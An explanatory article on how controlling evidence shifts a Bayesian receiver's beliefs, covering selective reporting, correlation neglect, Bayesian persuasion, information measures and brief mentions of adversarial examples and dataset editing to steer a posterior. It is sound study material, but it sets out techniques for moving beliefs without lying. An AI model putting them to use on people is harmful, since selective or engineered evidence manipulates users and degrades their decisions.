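# Shifting beliefs by controlling evidence in probabilistic models, and how this differs from adversarial examples

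## How beliefs respond to evidence, and who can control the evidence

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how an agent, such as a person, a statistical program or a language model, should revise its beliefs. The agent assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses and changes them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Because the rule is fixed, anyone who controls the evidence can partly control the conclusion, often without lying.

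Economists call the party that controls the evidence the sender, and the agent whose beliefs the sender tries to shift the receiver. Controlled evidence is evidence that a sender has designed, selected, timed, altered or framed to shift the receiver's beliefs. How far the sender can shift those beliefs depends partly on the arithmetic of updating and partly on what the receiver knows about the sender.

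### Bayes' rule in odds form

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who suspects that a die is loaded. She assigns probability 0.9 to the die being fair and 0.1 to it having one particular bias, where five comes up with probability 1/5 and each of the other sides with probability 4/25. These starting probabilities are her prior. A likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to a piece of evidence, so a five has likelihood 1/5 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair. Her posterior is what she believes after seeing the result of a throw.

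The sums are easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. Alice's prior odds on "loaded" are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1/9. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For a five, it is 1/5 divided by 1/6, which is 6/5. This raises Alice's odds from 1/9 to 2/15, a probability of 2/17, or about 0.118. Any other result has a likelihood ratio of 24/25 and lowers her probability to 8/83, or about 0.096. One throw should change her belief only a little, as it does here, because the bias is so slight.

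More throws bring more ratios. Once we fix whether the die is fair or loaded, the throws are independent of each other, so their likelihood ratios multiply. Take logarithms and they add:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + …

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. In natural logarithms, Alice's log odds start at −2.20, and each five adds 0.18, however convinced she already is. She needs thirteen fives in a row to pass even odds.

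Adding works only because the throws are independent. If two friends tell Alice about the same throw of a five, the second report gives her no new evidence, but if she mistakes it for a second throw, she will still add another 0.18.

### The average posterior equals the prior

Before she throws, what should Alice expect her posterior to be? Exactly 0.1. Write H for the hypothesis and e for a possible result, and sum over all the results:

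Σ P(e) × P(H given e) = Σ P(H and e)

= P(H)

The first line uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because one of the results has to happen. In Alice's case, a five has overall probability 0.17 and anything else 0.83, so the sum is 0.17 × 2/17 + 0.83 × 8/83 = 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10.

A receiver with a correct model of its evidence cannot expect that evidence to push its belief in a known direction. If it could, it should already have changed its belief. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that this is as true for the next hundred billion observations as for the next one. Probabilists call this the martingale property, and it is the subject of *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning.

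The rule fixes the average change in belief but leaves the chances of a rise or a fall almost unconstrained. In an example from Metodiev and colleagues, an analyst compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias and, after five heads in a row, gives the unknown bias a probability of 0.84. A sixth head has probability 0.80 and would raise that figure to 0.90. A tail has probability 0.20 and would cut it to 0.60. A rise is much more likely, but the average change is zero because the fall would be larger. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that a rational receiver's updating constrains only the average: for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it. A sender that only needs the belief to cross a threshold therefore has many tests to choose from.

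The average also uses the receiver's own probabilities. Someone who knows that the die is loaded will weight the results differently and expect Alice's belief in "loaded" to rise, though only from 0.1 to 0.10064. Francetich and Kreps prove that this average never falls below the prior when the hypothesis is true, a result they trace through the statistician I. J. Good to Alan Turing. A sender that knows more than the receiver can therefore predict which way the receiver's belief will move on average, but if the evidence is honest and the receiver understands it, the belief will move towards the truth on average.

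This assumes that the receiver is right about how the evidence was produced. Suppose a friend throws the die out of Alice's sight until a five comes up, then tells her "I threw a five". If she treats this as news of a single throw, her probability that the die is loaded rises to 0.118 whether the die is fair or loaded, so her average posterior is above her prior. After thirteen such reports, which take about 78 throws of a fair die, she thinks the die is probably loaded.

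A receiver that wrongly assumes its signals are independent can be misled even more. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, considers a world in one of two equally likely states, 1 or 0, and a receiver that sees ten signals, each right 60 percent of the time. The receiver assumes that the signals err independently, but the sender correlates them. In state 1, all ten signals read "1" with probability 1/3, and exactly four do with probability 2/3. In state 0, the same probabilities apply to signals that read "0". Each signal is still right 60 percent of the time, so checking any one of them would not reveal the correlation. When the state is 1 and only four signals read "1", the receiver gives state 1 a probability of about 0.31. In either state, the receiver favors the wrong one two-thirds of the time.

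The average posterior in this example is still one half because the errors in the two states mirror each other, but this need not hold in general. By the general theorem, a sender with enough signals can bring the receiver arbitrarily close to any belief in either state, with probability approaching one. For example, it could make the receiver nearly certain of state 1 in both states. Levy and colleagues present this as a worst case, in which the sender controls the whole arrangement and the receiver perceives no correlation at all.

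The average rule can fail when the receiver's model is wrong, but it does not always fail. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* studies an agent that fits a mistaken diagram of causes and effects to accurate long-run data. The agent's forecasts are guaranteed to be right on average exactly when the diagram directly links every two variables that it treats as causes of a third. This condition fails if the public believes that national output and central bank policy are unrelated causes of inflation. In Spiegler's model, a central bank can exploit that error to keep inflation above what the public expects on average.

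### Naive and strategic receivers

Alice is a naive receiver because she treats her friend's evidence as if nobody had interfered with it. A strategic receiver models the sender's aims and options and discounts the evidence accordingly. It would consider how probable it is that this friend would report a five, rather than how probable a five is. Since the friend keeps throwing until a five appears, the report is certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the strategic receiver's belief stays at 0.10. Little (2023), an overview of formal work on persuasion, considers only strategic receivers, who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule.

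A receiver that knows how the signals were arranged can be far more accurate than a naive one. In the ten-signal example, four or ten readings of "1" occur only in state 1, and zero or six occur only in state 0. A receiver that knew this would always identify the state correctly, while the naive receiver is wrong two times in three on the same evidence.

However, even a strategic receiver can be influenced. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver knows that the sender chose the test for its own benefit, and the sender can still gain. A receiver can also be strategic about some kinds of manipulation and not others. For example, it may allow for a salesman leaving out unfavorable facts but never consider that the figures are forged.

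### Where a sender can intervene

A sender can take hold of the evidence at five points, and the die serves for all of them.

- The design of the test. The sender decides in advance what the receiver will be able to learn. If Alice hears only whether the throw was odd or even, the most suspicious result she can get has a likelihood ratio of 26/25 instead of 6/5. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the case of a drug company that chooses which initial animal tests to perform.
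- The choice of facts. The sender sees many true results and passes on some of them, like the friend who mentions only fives.
- The time of stopping. The sender throws in full view and stops when the tally suits it.
- The data themselves. The sender changes a three to a five in the record. A sender that tampers in this way is an attacker.
- The model used to read the data. The sender leaves the record alone and tells Alice that loaded dice show a five half the time. If she believes it, the likelihood ratio for a five becomes 3, and a single true five takes her from 0.10 to 0.25.

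Economists have mostly studied these powers separately. In the literature on disclosure, for instance, the sender can withhold data but cannot fake them. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, combine two of them, with a sender that chooses which variables the receiver sees and also proposes a causal story to connect them. (Their "naïve" receiver is a more specific creature than Alice: it accepts any causal story that fits the data.)

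The average rule still holds when a sender designs the test, because the receiver's likelihoods remain correct. It also holds when the sender chooses when to stop, provided the receiver sees every throw. To shift the average itself, the sender needs the receiver to be mistaken about which facts were left out, whether the record is genuine, or what the record means.

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it, although the correct answer has stayed the same. For example, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by less than a person would notice, and the model gives it a different label.

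### Persuasion and manipulation

A sender that moves a belief may be teaching, or may be doing something most people would resent. Writers on influence usually separate the two by how the influence works. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) count an AI system's output as rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They add that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, because a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and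 shame the client in the same session.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Pressure has no obvious place in Bayes' rule, because a person can apply it, for example by nagging, without offering any evidence.

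Alice's friend, who reports only fives, is a harder case because every report is true. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents that influence one another, defines deception as introducing false inputs, so the friend does not seem to be deceiving Alice by that definition. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, which fits if the friend knows that the die is fair. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, counts a similar kind of selective reporting as manipulation. In McKenna's example, a historian who selects only the facts that flatter a favoured figure is being manipulative, however objective the style.

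In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a more sympathetic version, in which the persuader sincerely believes the thesis and argues for it soundly, but deliberately leaves out a true fact for fear that it would mislead the listener. Breakey calls this rational manipulation only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Jurors and customers do have such a reason, because jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them and customers know that salespeople are trying to sell them something. This condition is close to the distinction between naive and strategic receivers.

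Bayes' rule cannot settle whether a persuader has wronged or manipulated a listener, because its only inputs are a prior and a likelihood ratio. Breakey's persuader may well leave the listener with a more accurate belief than before, and in Breakey's view still wrongs them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver understands exactly what the sender is doing, and whether the sender manipulates the receiver is debatable. If Alice gives a reported five a likelihood ratio of 6/5, her belief moves to 0.118 whether her friend threw once and told her the result or kept throwing all afternoon. Whether the friend wronged her depends instead on what the friend intended and what Alice had reason to expect.

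## Measuring a change of belief in bits and nats

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good gives a reason not to measure how far a sender has shifted a belief by subtracting the prior from the posterior. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 are both 25 percentage points, but a receiver can reach 1 only by ruling out the alternative completely, which ordinary evidence never does.

Logarithms avoid this problem, and several logarithmic measures are in use. All are expressed in bits (base 2) or nats (base e), with one nat equal to about 1.443 bits. But they measure different things, so a shift that is large on one can be tiny on another.

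### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence measures how strongly a message favors a hypothesis over its negation. If m is whatever the receiver gets to see, then

weight of evidence = log [P(m given H) / P(m given not H)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the amount the message adds to the receiver's log-odds. Each five adds 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits, for Alice.

Alan Turing used this quantity to break codes in the Second World War. Good, his main statistical assistant, recalls the work in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). The codebreakers added up weights of evidence on printed sheets from the town of Banbury, so Turing named the base-10 unit the ban, and a tenth of it the deciban. One bit is about 3 decibans. Good thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. A single five is worth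 0.8 decibans, so Alice might barely notice it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces the idea to earlier work, with the likelihood ratio going back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and the phrase "weight of evidence" to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in 1878.

A sender needs to supply a weight of evidence of 3.2 bits to move a receiver from a prior of 10 percent to even odds, and 10 bits to move a receiver there from a prior of 0.1 percent.

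### KL divergence

Receivers often have more than two hypotheses in mind. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior gives one number for the change in all of them:

KL = Σ P(h given m) × log [P(h given m) / P(h)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h. Each logarithm shows how much the probability of one hypothesis has changed, and the posterior probabilities serve as weights. KL divergence measures how much the message changed the receiver's beliefs overall. It is zero if the message changed nothing and positive otherwise. Because the weights come from the posterior, the measure is asymmetric. Raising a belief from 1 percent to 11 percent is a change of 0.24 bits, but lowering it from 11 percent to 1 percent is a change of only 0.12 bits.

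Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, call this quantity Bayesian surprise and distinguish it from rarity. On a screen of randomly colored pixels, every frame is extremely improbable, but a viewer soon stops learning from new frames. To test whether surprise attracts attention, they tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and computed the surprise at each point on the screen. They found that 72 percent of gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average. The figure was 84 percent for spots that all four viewers of a clip chose. The surprise values came from simple statistical models of image patches, and the experiment did not measure what the viewers believed, so it supports KL divergence only as a predictor of where people look.

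An attacker can also edit a dataset to minimize the KL divergence between the receiver's posterior and a chosen target posterior.

Some researchers prefer a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the prior and the posterior with the distribution halfway between them:

JS = ½ KL(posterior from halfway) + ½ KL(prior from halfway)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the prior from the posterior by seeing one hypothesis drawn from either. If a fair coin toss decides which distribution the hypothesis is drawn from, the divergence is the average amount of information the hypothesis gives about the toss, so it can never exceed one bit. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) uses it to measure how far one language model's arguments shift the beliefs of another. Its weakness for this purpose is that it doesn't show whether beliefs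 moved toward the argument's conclusion or away from it. A shift from 50 percent to 60 gets the same score as a shift from 50 percent to 40.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain the receiver is:

entropy = −Σ P(h) × log P(h)

The entropy of a belief over two hypotheses is one bit at even odds and falls to zero as either becomes certain. The change in entropy therefore shows whether a message left the receiver more or less certain, but not whether it changed the receiver's mind.

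Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, use five rival hypotheses to distinguish entropy reduction from KL divergence. The leading hypothesis has probability 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each. If an experiment brings all five to 0.2, the entropy rises from 1.77 bits to 2.32. If it instead swaps the leading hypothesis's probability with that of another, the entropy does not change, although the receiver now favors a different hypothesis. The KL divergence is 0.48 bits for the leveling and 1.29 bits for the swap. Roche and Shogenji argue that both results are plainly informative, so a reduction in entropy cannot be what makes a finding valuable.

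Entropy can rise while a belief moves towards the truth. Suppose that H is true and the probability the receiver assigns to it rises from 1 percent to 11 percent. The receiver's entropy then rises from 0.08 bits to 0.50, because the receiver began confident that H was false and entropy increases as the probability approaches 50 percent. Someone who measured only entropy therefore could not distinguish a sender that corrects an error from one that spreads doubt about a fact.

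Mutual information is an average that the receiver can work out before any message arrives:

mutual information = Σ P(m) × KL(m)

Here KL(m) is the KL divergence that message m would cause. Roche and Shogenji show that averaging the reduction in entropy over all the messages gives the same total, although the two measures can differ for any single message. Mutual information therefore measures the test rather than any one result. For a throw of Alice's die, a five would shift her belief by 0.0024 bits and any other result by 0.0001, so the mutual information is about 0.0005 bits.

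### How the measures rank the same shifts

The table applies four measures to a receiver with a single yes-or-no belief. All figures are in bits.

| Belief in H | Weight of evidence | KL divergence | Change in entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.58 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.007 |
| 1% to 11% | 3.6 | 0.24 | +0.42 | 0.037 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 3.3 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.003 |
| 10% to 90% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.53 |

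In percentage points, the move from 50% to 60% is the same size as the move from 1% to 11% and much larger than the move from 99% to 99.9%. The move from 50% to 60% is by far the smallest of the four when measured by weight of evidence, but the move from 99% to 99.9% is the smallest when measured by KL divergence.

The reason is that log-odds depend on ratios, wherever on the scale they occur. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the chance of being wrong by a factor of ten, which takes strong evidence. KL divergence weights each ratio by the posterior probability of the hypothesis it belongs to, and the tenfold cut belongs to a possibility that now has a probability of only 0.1 percent. For a small step from a belief p, the two are related by

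KL in nats ≈ ½ × p × (1 − p) × (weight of evidence in nats)²

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so the same small weight of evidence produces about 25 times as much KL divergence in an undecided receiver as in a nearly certain one.

Both rankings are valid. An engineer who needs to cut a failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand cares about the step from 99% to 99.9%, and should use log-odds. KL divergence suits someone who wants to know how much the receiver's overall view has changed. A claim that a message "shifted belief by three bits" means little unless it names the measure, and preferably also gives the probabilities before and after.

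### Bounding every belief in a network

A receiver that changes one belief usually has to change others. A Bayesian network represents the connections between beliefs as a diagram of variables, where each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. If a sender persuades the receiver to change one table, how far can the receiver's other beliefs move?

Differences in plain probability give no useful limit. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) describes a network in which an infinitesimal change to one entry moves the answer to a question by 0.5. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use a distance that does give a limit:

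D = log max [P′(w) / P(w)] − log min [P′(w) / P(w)]

P and P′ are the old and new distributions, and w ranges over assignments of a value to every variable. The log-odds of any event, given any evidence, can change by at most D.

To prove this, let R be the largest of the ratios and r the smallest. The odds of an event are the total probability of the worlds where it happens divided by the total for the worlds where it does not. The change multiplies the top of that fraction by at most R and the bottom by at least r, so it multiplies the odds by at most R/r, whose logarithm is D. Conditioning on evidence only restricts which worlds enter the two totals, so the same bound holds.

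In one of Chan and Darwiche's examples, smoke is visible, people are leaving the building, and the network gives a 2.87 percent probability that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. The user wants to lower this to 2.5 percent by changing the table for the alarm. Changing a single entry, the probability that tampering without a fire sets off the alarm, from 85 percent to 67.7 percent achieves this at a distance of 0.995 nats. Making smaller changes to all the entries in the table achieves it at a distance of 0.445 nats. A belief elsewhere in the network that stood at 50 percent could end up anywhere from 27 to 73 percent after the single change, but only from 39 to 61 percent after the smaller changes.

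KL divergence cannot provide this guarantee. If a belief rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is less than 0.01 bits, but the odds have grown a thousandfold. A receiver deciding whether to insure against the event would need to reconsider.

The guarantee has drawbacks. D is infinite if the change makes a possible world impossible, however improbable that world was. D can also be hard to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) notes that calculating either D or KL divergence between two networks is intractable in general. Chan and Darwiche avoid this difficulty when only one table changes, because D then depends only on that table.

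For a single yes-or-no belief, D is the absolute value of the weight of evidence. With more than two hypotheses, D compares the hypothesis that makes the message most probable with the one that makes it least probable.

### Moving a belief in small steps

Goehle and Griffin (2023), in *Free Entropy Minimizing Persuasion in a Predictor-Corrector Dynamic*, treat persuasion as moving a belief along a path, at a cost. They measure the cost with the Fisher–Rao metric, which defines the length of a path through the space of probability distributions. For a yes-or-no belief, the shortest path from p to q has length

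d = 2 × |arcsin √q − arcsin √p|

For short steps, the KL divergence in nats is approximately half the square of d. The move from 50 to 60 percent has length 0.201, which gives about 0.020 nats, or 0.029 bits, in agreement with the table.

Because KL divergence depends on the square of the distance between beliefs, several small steps add up to less than one large step. A move from 10 percent to 90 in one jump has a KL divergence of 2.5 bits. With a stop at 50 percent, the two KL divergences add up to half as much, and with ten equal steps they add up to about a tenth. Goehle and Griffin suggest that a sender who spreads out the change in this way is less likely to arouse suspicion, but they work with mathematical models of belief, which don't show whether people respond like this. The sender still needs the same total evidence, because the weights of evidence for the steps add up to 6.3 bits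 however many steps there are.

### The cap on a single message

How far can one message raise a belief? The probability that H is true and m arrives cannot exceed the probability that H is true. Therefore

P(H given m) = P(H and m) / P(m) ≤ P(H) / P(m)

and, dividing both sides by P(H),

P(H given m) / P(H) ≤ 1 / P(m)

A sender can multiply the receiver's probability for a hypothesis by 2^n only with a message that the receiver expected with probability at most 2^−n. For example, a single message can raise the receiver's probability from 1 percent to 64 percent only if the receiver had given that message at most a 1 in 64 chance of arriving.

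A rare message can move the belief by less than the cap. Alice gives a five a probability of 0.17, so seeing one could multiply her belief in "loaded" by at most 5.9, and would do so only if a loaded die always showed a five. It actually multiplies her belief by 1.18. The random pixels are an extreme case, since each frame has a tiny probability but doesn't change the viewer's beliefs.

KL divergence has a similar cap. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits the rarity of an observation into two parts:

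−log P(m) = KL + U

U is the posterior-weighted average of −log P(m given h). For a message from a discrete set, U cannot be negative, so the KL divergence is at most −log P(m). A message with probability 1/8 can cause at most three bits of KL divergence.

Researchers on privacy use the same ratio to measure how much a published result gives away. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) considers an adversary who tries to guess something about secret data, and compares the adversary's chance of success after seeing one particular result with the chance before. In the worst case, as *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) sets out, the logarithm of this ratio is

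log max [P(m given h) / P(m)]

This can never exceed −log P(m) either.

The cap applies to groups of messages as well as single ones, so it limits long messages even though any particular page of text is astronomically improbable. Suppose each message in a group would multiply the receiver's belief in H by at least 2^n. Learning only that one of them had arrived would also multiply the belief by at least 2^n, because the resulting belief is an average of the beliefs after each message. The receiver must therefore give the whole group a probability of at most 2^−n. For example, a receiver with consistent beliefs can expect at most a 1 in 64 chance of reading an essay, of any length, that multiplies its belief by at least 64.

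The cap applies to probabilities, not log-odds. Suppose a receiver is 99 percent sure that a machine is sound, and an inspection that catches nine faults in ten finds nothing. The receiver's confidence rises to 99.9 percent, a gain of 3.3 bits in log-odds, even though the receiver gave this result a probability of 99 percent. This is consistent with the cap because the probability of "sound" has hardly grown.

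More importantly for a sender, P(m) is the receiver's own probability for the message, which may differ from how often the message arrives. With a naive receiver, the sender can pick a message the receiver considers rare and send it every time, so the cap limits the size of each rise in belief but not how often the sender can cause one. A strategic receiver who knows that the sender would always send m gives it a probability of 1, so the cap allows no rise.

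### What a channel of n bits limits

A sender who can transmit only n bits can choose from at most 2^n messages. More generally, the capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between its input and output, over all ways of using it. If the receiver understands how the sender uses the channel, the message can give the receiver, on average, at most n bits of information about any hypothesis.

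Capacity also limits guessing. With 2^n possible messages, the receiver's overall chance of guessing a secret is at most 2^n times what it was without a message. For each message, the chance that it arrives and the receiver then guesses correctly cannot exceed the prior probability of the secret the receiver would guess. Adding these chances over all 2^n messages gives the bound. One bit about a random four-digit PIN can therefore raise the chance of guessing it from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2 in 10,000.

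These limits apply to averages, and a single message can change belief by far more. For example, a perfect fire alarm sends one bit each night by either sounding or staying silent. If the probability of a fire on any night is 1 in 1,000, the mutual information between the alarm and the fire is only 0.011 bits, because on most nights the alarm is silent and belief barely changes. But when the alarm sounds, belief in a fire goes from 0.1 percent to certainty, a KL divergence of 10 bits.

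An intruder who can set off the alarm at will can use that one bit to empty the building. If the people inside trust the alarm completely, the intruder can shift their beliefs by ten bits every night through a one-bit channel. This does not contradict the limit on the average, because that limit applies when the receiver's probabilities match how often the messages really arrive. The harm depends on what the receiver would do on hearing the alarm, so the number of bits alone does not determine it. A sender with a narrow channel will want to use it for the messages that change the receiver's actions.

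Even when nobody interferes with the evidence, its weight can vary widely around the average. Good describes a result of Turing's for evidence made up of many small pieces, whose total weight follows a bell curve. In nats, the variance of the total is then twice its mean. If the evidence favors the true hypothesis by 16 decibans on average (a factor of 40), there is still a 1 in 740 chance that it will favor the wrong one by a factor of more than 100. Good found this spread disturbing in the case of radar.

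### Accuracy and decisions

None of these measures shows whether the receiver's belief became more accurate. Roche and Shogenji come closest. They score a belief's accuracy by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, and interpret KL divergence as the improvement in accuracy that the receiver should expect from having updated. But this expectation uses the receiver's own posterior, which the sender may have corrupted.

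For example, Alice's thirteen reported fives raise her belief in "loaded" from 10 percent to 54 percent, a KL divergence of 0.88 bits. By her own estimate, she has therefore gained 0.88 bits of accuracy. She has actually gained 2.4 bits if the die is loaded and lost 1.0 bit if it is fair. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, so someone would have to examine the die to find out which has happened.

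The measures also do not show whether a decision changed. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, imagine someone who will act only if a belief is above 0.5. News that moves the belief from 0.49 to 0.9 changes what the person does, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 does not. Yet the two shifts are almost the same size by both measures, at 3.2 and 3.1 bits in weight of evidence and 0.55 and 0.51 bits in KL divergence.

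Frankel and Kamenica ask which measures of information match the value of news in at least one decision problem. KL divergence qualifies because it equals the value of the news to someone whose payoff is the logarithmic score. They also prove that no metric can match the value of news in any decision problem. A metric is a symmetric measure under which going through an intermediate belief is never shorter than going directly. This rules out the Chan–Darwiche and Fisher–Rao distances as measures of what news is worth, though they can still serve as a bound and a penalty.

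A sender who cares only about the decision can exploit this gap. If the receiver acts when its belief is above 0.5, moving that belief from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough to change the decision. This takes 0.12 bits of evidence, less than half of what Alice gets from a single five.

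## Designing the test whose result the receiver will see

A sender who reports every result truthfully can still gain by choosing what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayesian persuasion. In their model, the sender first picks a test, which is a rule giving the probability of each possible result in each state of the world. The receiver, who knows what the sender wants and which test the sender picked, learns the true result, updates by Bayes' rule and acts.

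### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. Both initially put that probability at 30 percent. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, and the law requires a full report of the outcome.

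Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfectly accurate investigation leads to a conviction in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and also three innocent defendants in seven. For 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Exonerating | 0 | 40 | 40 |

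Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the judge's belief of guilt to exactly 50 percent, and the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

No test can do better. Raising the belief from 30 percent to 50 percent multiplies it by 5/3. The cap on how far a message can raise a belief therefore limits the total probability of the results that lead to conviction to at most 3/5.

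The judge is never fooled, since a defendant with an incriminating result does have a 50 percent chance of being guilty. But the test doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate overall. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, and so does following the test, which replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption barely affects the result, because a slightly more accurate test that raises the judge's belief in guilt to 51 percent still produces convictions in 58.8 percent of cases.

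The prosecutor's test gives the judge 0.28 bits of information on average, whereas a perfectly accurate investigation would remove all 0.88 bits of entropy in the prior. An incriminating result carries log₂(7/3), or 1.22 bits, of weight of evidence towards guilt, but it leaves the judge less certain, raising the entropy to one bit. The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is only 0.13 bits after an incriminating result, compared with 0.51 bits after an exonerating one. Averaged over all cases, most of the information, 0.21 of the 0.28 bits, comes from exonerating results, when the prosecutor loses.

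### Which beliefs a sender can produce

The only limit on the sender is that the posteriors must average to the prior. For a yes-or-no question, it can therefore pick any belief p below the prior and any belief q above it. The receiver then reaches q with probability

(prior − p) / (q − p)

The prosecutor picks a test that leaves the judge's belief in guilt at either 0 or 50 percent, which leads to conviction in 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent, of cases. Beliefs of 10 and 50 percent would lead to conviction in only 50 percent of cases. The judge would acquit at 10 percent just as surely as at 0, so the prosecutor does best by making the judge's belief as low as possible in the cases that end in acquittal. No test could produce a belief of 40 percent in some cases and 60 percent in all the others, since both are above the prior of 30 percent.

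Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to construct the test from the chosen beliefs, by running Bayes' rule backwards:

P(result given state) = P(state given result) × P(result) / P(state)

An exonerating result should leave the judge certain of innocence and occur 40 percent of the time. An innocent defendant must therefore get one with probability 1 × 0.4 / 0.7, which is 4/7.

This construction may require a more accurate test than anyone can run. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore treat the result of the best available test as the state of the world, and the sender chooses how much to blur that result. If even the best available test could not raise the judge's belief above 45 percent, the prosecutor would get no convictions.

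The sender never needs more possible results than the receiver has actions. If two results lead to the same action, the sender can merge them, and the receiver will still take that action after seeing the merged result. Each result then amounts to a recommendation, such as "convict" or "acquit", that the receiver is willing to follow.

### The concave envelope

When interests are more complicated, the best test is harder to guess, but one can find it from a graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the payoff is 0 at every belief below 50 percent and 1 at 50 percent or above, so the graph is a single step.

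A test with two results corresponds to two points on this graph. Since the beliefs must average to the prior, the sender's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points. The best test uses the line that is highest there. Repeating this for every prior gives the graph's concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph.

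In the prosecutor's case, the string runs straight from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 50 percent, then stays level. The envelope is therefore

V(prior) = 2 × prior, up to a prior of 50 percent, and 1 above it

At 30 percent, the string's height is 0.6, while the original graph's is 0. The difference is what the prosecutor gains from persuasion. The ends of the string mark the beliefs that the best test produces.

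The envelope also shows when choosing the test doesn't help the sender. If the payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief, as it does for an advertiser paid for each percentage point, the graph is a straight line and no test helps on average. If the graph is concave, so that bad news lowers the sender's payoff more than equally strong good news raises it, the sender does best to reveal nothing. If it is convex, the sender should reveal everything.

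Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain whenever two conditions hold. First, there is some information the sender would want to share if it had it. Second, the receiver clearly prefers one action at the prior, so a small change of belief would not alter the decision. The second condition lets the receiver's belief fall in some cases without hurting the sender. A receiver choosing from a short list of actions almost always satisfies it.

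### A channel with limited capacity

So far, the receiver has seen the result exactly as it came out. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, ask what happens when the sender must use a channel that carries few messages or garbles them. The sender may have many similar cases to present and can bundle them together. They prove that the expected fall in the receiver's entropy per case cannot exceed the capacity available per case:

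H(prior) − Σ P(m) × H(posterior after m) ≤ capacity per case

Here H is entropy and the left-hand side is the mutual information between the state and the message. The bound holds because what the receiver sees depends on the state only through the sender's input to the channel. It therefore cannot carry more information about the state than about that input, and the channel's capacity limits how much it can carry about the input. The harder part of the theorem is showing that a sender with enough cases can get as close as it likes to the best payoff the bound allows, even though the receiver works out its own posterior and doesn't simply obey the sender.

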